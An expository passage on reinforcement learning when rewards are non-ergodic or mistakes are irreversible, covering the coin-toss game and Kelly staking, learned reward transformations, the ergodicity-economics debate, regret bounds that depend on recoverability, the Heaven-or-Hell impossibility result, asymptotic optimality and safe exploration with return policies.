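Baumann and colleagues list several other ways to lose reward-ergodicity. The environment may change over time, other agents may change their behaviour as they learn, or rewards may depend on what the agent has earned so far. The last case produces the sharpest conflict between the two averages.

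### The coin-toss game

The standard example comes from economics, and Baumann and colleagues trace it to Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann's *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014). An agent starts with 100 points and stakes a fraction f of its wealth on a fair coin flip. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%. The agent then plays again with whatever it has.

The average over agents grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05f per round, so staking everything (f = 1) gives the highest average. After two rounds of this, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 points. Their average is 110.25, but only one of the four is above the starting 100 points.

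A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over many rounds an agent gets about as many heads as tails, so its wealth is typically multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.95, per round. After 1,000 rounds, the average wealth is about 1.5 × 10²³ points and the median is about 10⁻²¹. About one agent in 7,000 gets the 558 or more heads needed to come out ahead. The few agents with far more heads than that account for nearly all of the average.

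To find the stake that is best for a typical agent, we take logarithms, because they turn repeated multiplication into addition. The average change in log wealth per round is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

By the law of large numbers, almost every agent's growth rate approaches g(f). The expression inside the logarithm is highest where its derivative, 0.1 − 0.4f, equals zero, so the best stake is f = 0.25. Typical wealth then grows by about 0.6% per round and reaches roughly 49,800 points after 1,000 rounds. It does not grow at f = 0.5, and it shrinks at any higher stake. Gamblers call the rule of choosing the stake that maximizes g(f) the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

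Looking further ahead does not help an agent that maximises the average, because here the average keeps growing, whereas in the two-action example it collapses over a long horizon. Average-reward learning, which maximises the long-run reward per step instead of a discounted sum, has the same problem. It averages over runs before letting time go to infinity, so it also favours staking everything.

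### What a learning algorithm does

A learning algorithm estimates the average from a limited number of runs, so it might miss the rare fortunes and learn a sensible policy by accident. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested this with PPO, the standard algorithm that also served as a baseline in Safety Gym. They trained it on the coin-toss game for 100,000 episodes and then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each.

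The median agent ended with 0.00025 points, while the mean was 115. Over a million runs of the same policy, the mean rose to about 48,000. The agent had evidently had enough lucky runs in training to learn that high stakes are rewarded. When the reward was instead the change in the logarithm of the agent's wealth, the median was 5,645 and the mean 15,883. Some training runs with transformed rewards got stuck at a stake of zero, so the agent neither won nor lost points.

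PPO was too cautious when trained with the exponential transformation behind entropic risk, a standard risk-averse objective, and consistently learned to stake nothing. Entropic risk does reduce the danger, but for a single round, the optimal stake under entropic risk is about 0.25/β points, however rich the agent is. At β = 1, an agent with 100 points would stake a quarter of a point, whereas the growth-optimal stake is 25 points.

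### Learning the right transformation

In the coin-toss game we know that the logarithm is the right transformation. In most environments nobody knows how rewards build up, so the 2023 paper estimates a transformation from data:

1. The agent completes a run, and the program records its accumulated return R after each step.
2. The program plots the squared size of each change in R against the value of R just before it, and fits a smooth curve v(R).
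3. It computes the transformation h(R) = ∫ 1/√v(R) dR, which compresses the scale where changes are large and stretches it where they are small.
4. The agent learns from the changes in h(R) instead of the original rewards.

In the coin-toss game, the changes are proportional to wealth, so √v is proportional to R and the integral gives the logarithm. PPO with a transformation learned this way reached a median of about 17,500 points. The procedure equalises the size of the changes but does not ensure that they are independent of each other, which full reward-ergodicity would require.

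Baumann and colleagues also added the transformation to REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, and tested it on two simulated machines. They trained a cart to balance a pole and a robot arm to reach a point, then doubled the pole's length and lengthened one of the arm's links by half. The transformation helped slightly on the cart. On the altered arm, REINFORCE still worked with the transformation but scored close to the minimum without it. These results, from five runs per method, are evidence that policies trained with the transformation tolerate a changed machine, but they provide little evidence about ruin over a long life.

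The method needs a whole run of returns before it can update the policy. It also assumes that one transformation suits every state and action, which is true of the coin-toss game but probably not of a complicated robot.

### Adding growth to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid learning a transformation. Their agent maximises a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × time-average growth rate,

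with λ between 0 and 1. For wealth that follows a standard continuous model of multiplicative growth, the growth rate is μ − σ²/2, where μ is the average percentage change and σ is its standard deviation. The formula also gives a good approximation for the coin-toss game. With everything staked, μ is 5% and σ is 45%, so the growth rate is about 5% − 10%, or −5%.

In an unknown environment, the program has to estimate growth from observed rewards. It adds up the rewards over a window of N steps, takes the N-th root of the sum's absolute value and restores the sign. According to Baumann and colleagues, an agent that maximised this estimate alone learned a winning strategy in the coin-toss game. Sheng and Baumann compared the weighted objective with ordinary multi-step Q-learning on two standard tasks. The weighted objective did better for every non-zero λ they tried in Lunar Lander, where a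 spacecraft must land gently, and for most values in pole balancing.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from long-run growth. The window was only two steps long in Lunar Lander and five in pole balancing. With N = 2, a reward total of 100 counts as 10 and a total of −100 counts as −10, so the term shrinks large losses as well as large gains. The theory also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other under the policy it follows, which excludes traps. The method so far handles only discrete actions, and a designer has to tune both λ and N.

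### Playing the game many times

A third approach, by Bert Verbruggen, Arne Vanhoyweghen and Vincent Ginis, changes the training but not the reward. The agent faces the same choice many times within one episode and carries its wealth forward, so it experiences the effects of compounding.

They tested this on a choice between a safe action and a gamble, each of which multiplies the agent's wealth. Suppose the safe action leaves wealth unchanged and the gamble multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. An agent that maximises average wealth gambles until the chance of losing exceeds 56%, whereas an agent that maximises long-run growth switches to the safe action at 44%. Agents trained on single rounds switched at the threshold for maximising the average, and agents trained on repeated rounds switched near the threshold for maximising growth. Agents with neural networks also did better in the coin-toss game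 after training on repeated rounds.

Baumann and colleagues explain that over long episodes extreme winnings become so rare that the average the agent observes moves towards the typical result. If so, the method works partly because the agent never sees the luckiest runs, which keep the true average in favour of the gamble. The agent must also learn how its state changes over time, which is difficult in a complex environment. None of the three approaches has yet gone beyond fairly simple tasks.

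### Growth as a kind of risk aversion

Maximising the growth rate in the coin-toss game is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Economists would call the logarithm a utility function, which gives the subjective value of each amount of money. It is risk-averse because each extra unit of wealth adds less value than the last.

Peters and Alexander Adamou generalised this link in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018). For given wealth dynamics, they look for a transformation of wealth whose changes are ergodic, meaning that the expected change equals the time average. An agent that uses this transformation as its utility function maximises long-run growth by maximising expected utility. The transformation is linear when gains add up, which makes the agent risk-neutral, and logarithmic when they multiply. The exponential function behind entropic risk fits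 returns that rise quickly at first and then ever more slowly, like those of a robot arm that quickly closes most of the distance to its target and then makes fine adjustments.

Other utility functions lead to different stakes. A common family has the form W^(1−c)/(1−c), where W is wealth and c is the degree of relative risk aversion. At c = 1, log W replaces this formula. The table shows the best constant stake in the coin-toss game for several values of c.

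| Risk aversion c | Best stake | Growth of average wealth per round | Growth of typical wealth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 100% | 5% | −5.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.62% | 0.47% |

### The economists' objection

Peters and others have built a research programme called ergodicity economics on this idea. They argue that growth can explain attitudes to risk without appealing to psychology. Baumann and colleagues consider this an advantage for machines, which have no psychology.

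Many economists reply that growth is one goal among several. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, shows for a standard investment problem that the growth-optimal portfolio is the one an investor with c = 1 would choose, and that other values of c give other portfolios. Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton criticised growth-optimal investing on similar grounds in the 1970s. Toda concedes that this point will not persuade anyone who rejects expected utility, and mainly objects that the programme makes few testable predictions. For instance, it offers no rule for how much an investor who also earns a salary should spend each year. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, is more neutral and works out which axioms a person's preferences must satisfy if that person wants to maximise growth.

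Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, give an example in which maximizing the growth rate leads to a choice hardly anyone would make. A person with $10,000 must choose between two three-round processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves a tiny fraction of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Process A has the higher growth rate because B's possible loss is so large, but B produces $10 million with probability above 99.9%.

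The example works because three rounds are far too few for the law of large numbers to take effect. Over a million rounds, B would almost certainly bring ruin too. A designer who maximises growth is therefore assuming that the agent will face similar gambles many times. The one-off gamble between 2 and 0 points per step raises a related problem, because its time average is random and the designer cannot choose by maximising it without also deciding how to treat risk.

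In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Matthew Ford and John Kay argued that ergodicity economics is traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification", and that no general theory of such decisions can leave out psychology. Oliver Hulme, Peters and nine co-authors, including Baumann and Verbruggen, answered in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) that Ford and Kay wrongly take the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. A lot of uncertainty can remain in the coin-toss game. With a 25% stake over 1,000 rounds, about two thirds of agents end with between 1,500 and 1.7 million points, even though these agents' growth rates are all between roughly 0.3% and 1% per round. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay maintain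 that their criticism remains unanswered.

The reply also appeals to experiments in which the two theories predict different behaviour. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder and colleagues, 2019) found that people became more risk-averse when gains and losses multiplied than when they added up. The estimate of c in the multiplicative condition was 1.15, close to the growth-optimal 1. Doctor and colleagues object that the final payment depended on only 10 randomly chosen rounds out of 312, so participants could not work out the real odds. They had more difficulty with this in the multiplicative condition, which could by itself explain their greater caution. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) again found strong evidence that people change their risk-taking with the dynamics, in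 a way consistent with long-run growth.

Such experiments can show how people decide, but not what a designer should want from a machine. The mathematics of the coin-toss game is also undisputed. If an agent will reinvest its gains many times and only its long-run wealth matters, staking everything is a bad policy under both theories, except for someone indifferent to risk.

### Risk measures for an agent that never stops learning

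A risk-averse objective can also account for long runs without using growth. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) consider continual learning, in which an agent operates indefinitely while its environment or task changes. They require that any risk measure for such an agent be computable from a finite memory, and that new observations be able to influence the agent's assessments and behaviour infinitely often.

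Rojas and Lee argue that the usual risk measures fail. A static measure, such as the CVaR of the whole return, assesses risk at one fixed time. If that time is infinitely far away, the agent needs infinite memory, and if it is finite, the measure ignores everything that happens afterwards. A nested measure is time-consistent, which they take to mean that new observations cannot change how the agent ranks its options.

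Their case against nested measures is weaker than their case against static ones. Under the usual definition, a reversal violates time consistency only if the agent would rank the two options the same way tomorrow whatever it observes in the meantime. So a driver can prefer the mountain road today and switch to the valley road after a forecast of snow without violating time consistency.

An ergodic risk measure, in Rojas and Lee's sense, is one that the agent can compute accurately from a finite stretch of recent experience and that does not strictly enforce time consistency. Their main example is the long-run average of the CVaR of the reward per step. To maximise it, the learning algorithm replaces each reward r with

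b − (1/α)(b − r)⁺,

where b is a running estimate of the value at risk. This is the expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, applied to single steps instead of whole runs. The algorithm then learns to maximise the average of the new rewards.

Rojas and Lee tested it in an environment with two states, where the agent can move freely between them. The red state gives rewards close to −0.7. The blue state gives rewards near −1.0 or −0.2 with equal probability, so it has the better average but the worse tail. For the first 50,000 steps, α was 0.9 and the agent learned to stay in the blue state. When α dropped to 0.1, the agent moved to the red state. In another test, α stayed at 0.25 while the reward distributions changed twice, and each time the agent found the state with the better CVaR.

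The tests show that the agent can revise its choice, but a wrong choice in them loses only a few steps of reward. The theory requires either that each policy's chain has a single recurrent class or that the agent can reach every state from every other. The two-action example meets neither condition. The coin-toss game also falls outside the theory, which assumes a finite number of states and bounded rewards, because wealth in the game has no upper limit.

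### Ruin that has left no record

Reward-ergodicity explains how a gamble can ruin an agent that knows the odds. Even if each round is favourable on average, the agent can be ruined if losses compound or if one loss ends the game. The remedy is to judge the gamble by its effect on a single agent that takes it repeatedly.

This remedy, like a risk-averse objective estimated from experience, does not help with a cause of ruin that the agent has never observed. Suppose that in any round of the coin-toss game in which the agent stakes something, the casino has a 1% chance of collapsing, in which case the agent loses all its wealth. The growth-optimal stake is then zero, because any positive stake leads to ruin sooner or later. But an agent that has played 50 rounds has a 61% chance of having seen no collapse. If it has seen none, its data fit the original game, so a transformation learned from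 them is still roughly the logarithm, and the best stake still appears to be about 25%.

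## Why do learning guarantees need mistakes to be recoverable?

Many learning algorithms come with proofs that they lose little reward while learning, even though an agent can be one step from disaster and have no record of the danger. Most of these proofs rest on the ergodicity assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel criticised. One of the best-known proofs shows where the assumption enters and what happens without it.

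### Regret and the diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns in one long run without discounting. They measure its performance by its regret after T steps:

regret = T × (best long-run average reward) − (total reward collected)

Regret includes all the reward the agent loses while it is learning, so a good final policy doesn't guarantee low regret. If regret grows sublinearly in the number of steps T, the average loss per step goes to zero. If it grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

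Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic in the same way as R-MAX. It works in rounds:

1. The program counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and estimates the rewards and transition probabilities.
2. It forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given these counts.
3. It finds the MDP in this set that allows the highest average reward, and the policy that achieves it.
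4. The agent follows this policy until it has doubled its number of tries of some action in some state. Then a new round begins.

Suppose there are S states and A actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 95%, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(20T)).

This is sublinear, since it grows only slightly faster than √T. D is the diameter of the MDP, which is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. It is finite when the environment is ergodic, and infinite when some state cannot be reached from another.

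The proof uses the diameter D to limit how much reward the agent loses from a wrong estimate. If UCRL2 is slightly wrong about where an action leads, its loss is roughly the error in the probabilities times the difference in value between the best and worst states. That difference is at most D, because an agent in a bad state can reach a good one in D steps on average and loses at most one point per step on the way. The errors shrink as the agent gathers data, and their sum over the run grows roughly as √T. If the agent can't get back from a bad state, the difference in value has no limit, so even a tiny error about the probability of a trap can cause an unlimited loss.

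The two-action example shows how the bound weakens as recovery takes longer. Suppose somebody frees a trapped agent after K steps on average. An agent that always takes the risky action needs 100 tries on average to fall into the trap, and gets a reward of 2 on 99 of them. Its long-run average reward is therefore 198/(100+K), which beats the careful action's 1 if rescue takes fewer than 98 steps. The diameter is the larger of K and 100, because even an agent trying to reach the trap would need 100 tries on average. With the rewards halved to fit the theorem, the bound falls below the trivial limit of one point per step after about 2.3 billion steps when K is 100, and after about 270 billion when K is 1,000. The actual regret can be far lower than the bound, but the theorem gives no guarantee if a trapped agent is never freed.

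No algorithm can remove the diameter from the bound. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is an MDP of diameter D in which its expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT), provided that S, A, D and T are large enough. UCRL-V, the algorithm in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019), matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, again only for communicating MDPs.

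Algorithms that learn in episodes rely on a different kind of recovery, the restart at the end of each episode. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, note that the length of an episode plays a similar role to measures like the diameter.

### States the agent can never reach

An environment can have an infinite diameter without being dangerous, because the diameter is also infinite when some states can never be reached. Programmers often define the states as all combinations of a few variables, and some of those combinations never occur. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a standard taxi simulation, where a state consists of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. Of its 500 states, 100 cannot be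 reached from any starting position.

Unreachable states do no harm themselves, but they cause problems for an optimistic agent. Because UCRL2 has never visited them, it assumes that they give the maximum reward and that some action might lead to them. It keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

TUCRL, an algorithm by Fruit and colleagues, temporarily stops trying to reach such states. If the agent has tried an action in some state more than about √(T/(SA)) times without reaching a particular unvisited state, TUCRL treats that transition as impossible. With S = 500 states and A = 6 actions, this threshold is about 32 tries after T = 3 million steps. Because the threshold rises with time, TUCRL later treats the transition as possible again and lets the agent retry it.

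TUCRL's regret is sublinear, and the main term in its bound uses the diameter of only the part of the environment that the agent can reach. In the taxi simulation, UCRL's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned normally. When Fruit and colleagues removed the 100 impossible states, the two algorithms performed about equally well.

The repeated checks keep reducing the agent's reward. Fruit and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where one action gives a steady average reward of 1/2. Another action leads with an unknown probability ε to a state where the agent can earn 1 per step. If ε is zero, every attempt is wasted, but if ε is small and positive, an agent that stops trying too early may miss the higher reward. They prove that no algorithm can both find the better state in a reasonable time whenever it is reachable and keep its regret logarithmic in T when it is not. An algorithm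 can avoid this dilemma if it knows in advance a suitable limit on how much the value can differ between states.

TUCRL does not protect an agent from traps, because its guarantee assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The trap in the two-action example violates this assumption, because the agent can enter it but cannot leave.

### Heaven or Hell

A small example proves that no algorithm can remove this gap. Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces it to work by Marcus Hutter in 2005. An agent must choose between two doors. One leads to Heaven, where every step gives a reward of 1, and the other to Hell, where every step gives a reward of 0. The agent can never leave either place. In the first of two possible worlds, Heaven is behind the left door, and in the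 second it is behind the right. The agent does not know which world it is in.

Take any rule for choosing a door, and let p be the probability that it picks the left one. Over the T steps that follow,

- the expected regret in the first world is (1−p) × T, because the agent goes to Hell with probability 1−p;
- the expected regret in the second world is p × T.

The two numbers add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, and no rule can guarantee sublinear regret in both worlds. More computing power or a better learning method would not help, because the agent has no information before it chooses and cannot use what it learns afterwards. Osband and Van Roy point out that this is true even if the agent knows the whole structure of the problem except which door is which. With ten doors and one Heaven, the same argument gives an expected regret of at least 0.9T in some world.

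If there were a way back from Hell that took D steps on average, the agent could open a door at random and return if necessary. It would lose about D points once, however long the run. But recoverability protects an agent only if it has enough time to recover. In a run much shorter than D steps, Hell would be just as bad as if it had no exit.

Even when an agent can always return to earlier states, it can face an unavoidable loss if two environments are hard to tell apart. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) constructs two communicating MDPs that a learner can distinguish only by finding one hidden state and taking a particular action there. An algorithm that loses less than T/4 on average in the first MDP must lose at least a certain amount in the second, and that amount grows with the number of states and actions. In Heaven or Hell, by contrast, the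 unavoidable loss grows with T.

### Caution cannot pick the door

None of the cautious objectives improves on this result. The worst outcome behind either door is 0 points, so a worst-case agent has no reason to prefer one. If a risk-averse agent considers both worlds equally likely, each door gives it T points with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The two returns have the same distribution, so an objective that depends only on that distribution, such as one based on CVaR, entropic risk or variance, cannot distinguish between the doors.

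An agent that maximises its expected reward under the worst model can gain by tossing a coin to choose a door. If it always picks the left door, its expected reward in the worse world is 0. A coin toss raises this to T/2 in both worlds, which is the best possible guarantee and corresponds to a regret of exactly T/2, but the agent still has a one-half chance of ending up in Hell.

Caution matters if the agent has a third option that it already knows to be safe. Suppose it can stay outside the doors and earn 0.6 per step. A worst-case agent will stay there forever. It never enters Hell, but it earns 0.4 less per step than an agent in Heaven, so its regret is still linear. Plaut and colleagues sort solutions to this dilemma into three groups, which assume that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that somebody helps it.

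### Judging the agent from where it stands

Some theorists avoid the problem by setting a weaker goal. Regret compares the agent with a policy that was optimal from the start. Asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter formalised in 2011, instead compares it with the best policy from its present position, whatever it did to get there.

The value of a policy here is its expected discounted return, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best value available after its history so far and the value of its own policy goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero on average over time. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. It need not be an MDP, because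 what happens next may depend on the entire history.

An agent in a trap meets this standard whatever it does. Every policy in Hell is worth 0, so the agent's policy is as good as the best one. Plaut and colleagues' own definition of regret compares the agent and its mentor along separate paths, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1, close to the maximum.

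Definitions of regret can hide the same concession. Jaksch and colleagues point out that some earlier work compared the learner with the optimal policy only in the states the learner visited. If the discount factor is 0, a policy that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret by this definition, even if it never reaches the states with the best rewards. Readers who see a claim of "no regret" should therefore check whether the comparison follows the learner's path or the path the optimal policy would have taken.

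### Environments that forgive

Another approach keeps the demanding goal but restricts the environments. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) ask which environments let an agent recover from mistakes well enough to reach the best long-run average reward. They start from the same notion of recoverability as above, but apply it to the upper limit of the average reward, since the average may keep fluctuating.

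Eventual recovery is not always enough, because the agent may have to test repeatedly. Ryabko and Hutter therefore define a stricter class, value-stable environments, where recovery must also be fast. They again compare an agent that starts to act optimally only after k moves with one that has done so from the beginning. The environment is value-stable if the late starter can catch up except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with k as k grows. For example, if the loss grows as √k, the agent might lose about 30 points after a thousand bad moves and about 1,000 after a million.

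They prove that for any countable collection of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best average reward in each. In the deterministic case, the policy adopts the first environment on the list that fits its observations and acts optimally for it. It occasionally tests another environment that would offer a higher reward. Each test either yields that reward or produces evidence against one of the candidates. The agent recovers quickly from each test, so the tests do not lower its long-run average reward. Every finite ergodic MDP is value-stable, so the result covers this usual case and more general ones.

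A counterexample shows why the speed of recovery matters. Action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b normally gives 0, but in some environments it starts to give 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has ever taken a. After taking a 1,000 times, the agent must take b 1,001 times in a row to find out whether the reward changes. The agent can always recover, but recovery takes longer the more often it has taken a. If b never gives a reward in the true environment, an agent that keeps running long enough tests will have spent at least half of its steps on b by the end of each test, so its average reward repeatedly falls to 1/2 or less. If it stops testing, it fails in one of the environments where b does start to give 2.

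Ryabko and Hutter show that even in merely recoverable environments, the agent's average reward can be guaranteed to come as close as desired to the best level infinitely often, though it may fall far below that level in between.

They also define a worst-case optimal value for environments where mistakes can be permanent. This value is the average reward that remains attainable after the most damaging history. Under conditions similar to value-stability, a single policy can reach at least this value in every environment on a countable list. In the two-action example, however, the most damaging history ends in the trap, so the worst-case optimal value is 0 and any policy reaches it. The table applies these standards to an agent that chose the wrong door in Heaven or Hell.

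| Standard | The agent is compared with | Verdict on an agent in Hell |
|---|---|---|
| Sublinear regret | The best policy from the start | Fails |
| Best long-run average reward | The best policy from the start | Fails |
| Asymptotic optimality | The best policy from its present position | Succeeds |
| Worst-case optimal value | What is attainable after the worst history | Succeeds |

### Destroyed or incapacitated

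An agent can fall into a trap and still count as asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that requiring asymptotic optimality also leads the agent into traps, because an agent that must succeed in every computable environment has to explore so thoroughly that it eventually tries whatever could destroy it.

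Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward for ever. They call this assumption "No Heaven". The agent can still receive the maximum reward on infinitely many steps. The assumption rules out the one case in which an agent could safely stop exploring, because nothing can be better than what it already has.

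The core of the proof is a "try everything" lemma. Take any situation that a program can recognise and that recurs infinitely often, and any computable plan of action lasting a fixed number of steps. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then carry out the plan from that situation infinitely often, with probability 1. For a plan of one step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent takes the action in this situation only finitely often, say twice.
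2. Imagine a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until the agent takes the action there for the third time. From then on, the twin pays the maximum reward for ever. The agent must do well in the twin too, because the twin fits the definition of a computable environment.
3. Since the third time never comes, the agent sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way in both.
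4. In the twin, the best available value is 1 whenever the situation recurs. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the premise.

Cohen and colleagues extend this to longer plans one step at a time. Their twin gives the maximum reward after the event, whereas the twin that restrains Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent gives none.

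The theorem follows quickly. Suppose some recurring situation always offers a plan with at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent will carry out that plan again and again. Its probability of survival is at most 37% over 1,000 attempts, at most 0.005% over 10,000, and zero over infinitely many.

In the two-action example, the agent can take the risky action at every step. Only the risky action gives the maximum reward, and it eventually leads to the trap, so no policy can earn the maximum reward forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore falls into the trap with probability 1, even at γ = 0.999, where an informed agent would never take the risky action.

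The full theorem says that any event, not just destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that this would be a huge loss of ability for a capable agent in the real world, and compare it with being in a mental hospital, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-harm.

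The term "incapacitated" sounds harsher than its definition, which covers any agent that is unable to destroy itself. A chess program fits the definition because no move can destroy it, though nobody would call it incapacitated, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. An agent would also fit if its operators had removed every serious hazard from its surroundings and left it free to do useful work. The theorem therefore rules out an agent that keeps the power to destroy itself and never uses it, but it does not predict that every agent it covers will come to harm. Because the theorem applies to any event, it also rules out an agent that keeps the power to injure a bystander and never uses it.

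For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or opportunities to cause it become so rare that they no longer make up a fixed share of the agent's time. Cohen and colleagues discuss three known agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. One uses Thompson sampling, which means it repeatedly draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts optimally for it. All three agents satisfy the "try everything" lemma even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

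### An agent that stops exploring

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly. The idea seemed unlikely and too dangerous to test, so the author never tried it and may have missed a huge opportunity. Most people would call that choice sensible, but it violates asymptotic optimality.

A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same decision. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimist, it keeps a probability for each environment it considers possible, but it maximises its expected return averaged over all of them. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 giving 0 forever, 1/4 to i = 0, and smaller and smaller probabilities to later steps. Its discount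 factor is 0.9.

On the first step, the agent should try action 1. With probability 1/4 the action pays at once and for ever, which is worth 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step and goes back to action 0, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is more than the 0.5 it gets from action 0.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and again receives nothing. The probability of "never" is then 102/103, or about 99%. Even if we assume that the action would pay immediately in all the remaining cases, another try is worth at most

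(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore stops exploring. If action 1 starts to pay at step 150, the agent will miss half of the available reward for the rest of its life.

This agent is not asymptotically optimal, but its decision to stop experimenting is reasonable given its beliefs. Stopping also lets it avoid a danger indefinitely. However, it is not guaranteed to stop in time, and with different initial beliefs, a Bayes-optimal agent might try a deadly action on the first step.

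### Which agents the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers agents that are guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment. They state that their results apply to any agent that acts, observes the payoff and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Taken literally, this is too broad, because regarding every computable environment as possible is a much weaker requirement than being guaranteed to succeed in all of them. AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal agent, gives every computable environment some probability, yet it may stop exploring and is not asymptotically optimal.

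The proof also depends on the twin in which one more try leads to the maximum reward forever. An agent with good reason to rule out that twin doesn't need the extra try. In the two-action example at γ = 0.999, the careful policy is better whenever the trap probability is above about 0.1%. If the agent knows the rewards and that the trap probability is at least 0.2%, it can choose the careful action forever and still be optimal in every environment it considers possible. Similarly, an engineer who tells a robot that there is no reward at the bottom of a cliff removes its reason to jump. Such knowledge protects the agent only if it is correct, since a false belief that an action is safe can lead the agent into a trap.

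The theorem also doesn't specify a time by which the agent will be destroyed. Destruction has probability 1 over an infinite life, but the attempts may become so rare that a particular agent would survive longer than anyone intends to run it. The theorem therefore implies little about a robot that will work for ten years and has to perform well in one type of warehouse.

Cohen and colleagues mainly criticize the habit of assuming ergodicity and hoping that the results carry over. An algorithm designed for an ergodic environment can fail catastrophically in a real one, because the assumption excludes catastrophe. Researchers also often assume that noise follows a normal distribution, but when it doesn't, their algorithms usually get only slightly worse. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

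Prior knowledge can also take the form of a map that shows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) develops learning methods that require such a map in advance, for environments with irreversible moves, such as descending a slope too steep to climb back up. In the two-action example, the map would show before the first step that the risky action can lead somewhere with no exit. In Heaven or Hell, it would not help the program choose a door, because both doors lead to places with no exit and the map does not show which one gives reward.

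## How can an agent explore only where it can get back?

An agent can avoid traps in an unforgiving environment if it goes only to places from which it can return. It then gives up whatever it could find only in places it can't return from. It also needs some prior knowledge, because it has to judge whether it can get back before it sets out.

### Policies that keep a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel turned this idea into a precise condition. The agent starts in a home state and follows an exploration policy. At some moment, the recall time, somebody calls it back, and it switches to a return policy. For a helicopter, home could be standing on the ground, and the recall could come when fuel runs low. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy exists for which

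probability that the agent gets back to its home state after the recall ≥ δ.

The designer chooses the safety level δ. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every MDP it considers possible. It averages over all of these MDPs, so the probability of getting back accounts for both bad luck and the agent's ignorance. In an ergodic environment, every policy is δ-safe for every δ. In other environments, δ = 1 is usually too strict, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that some sequence of events will break the machine.

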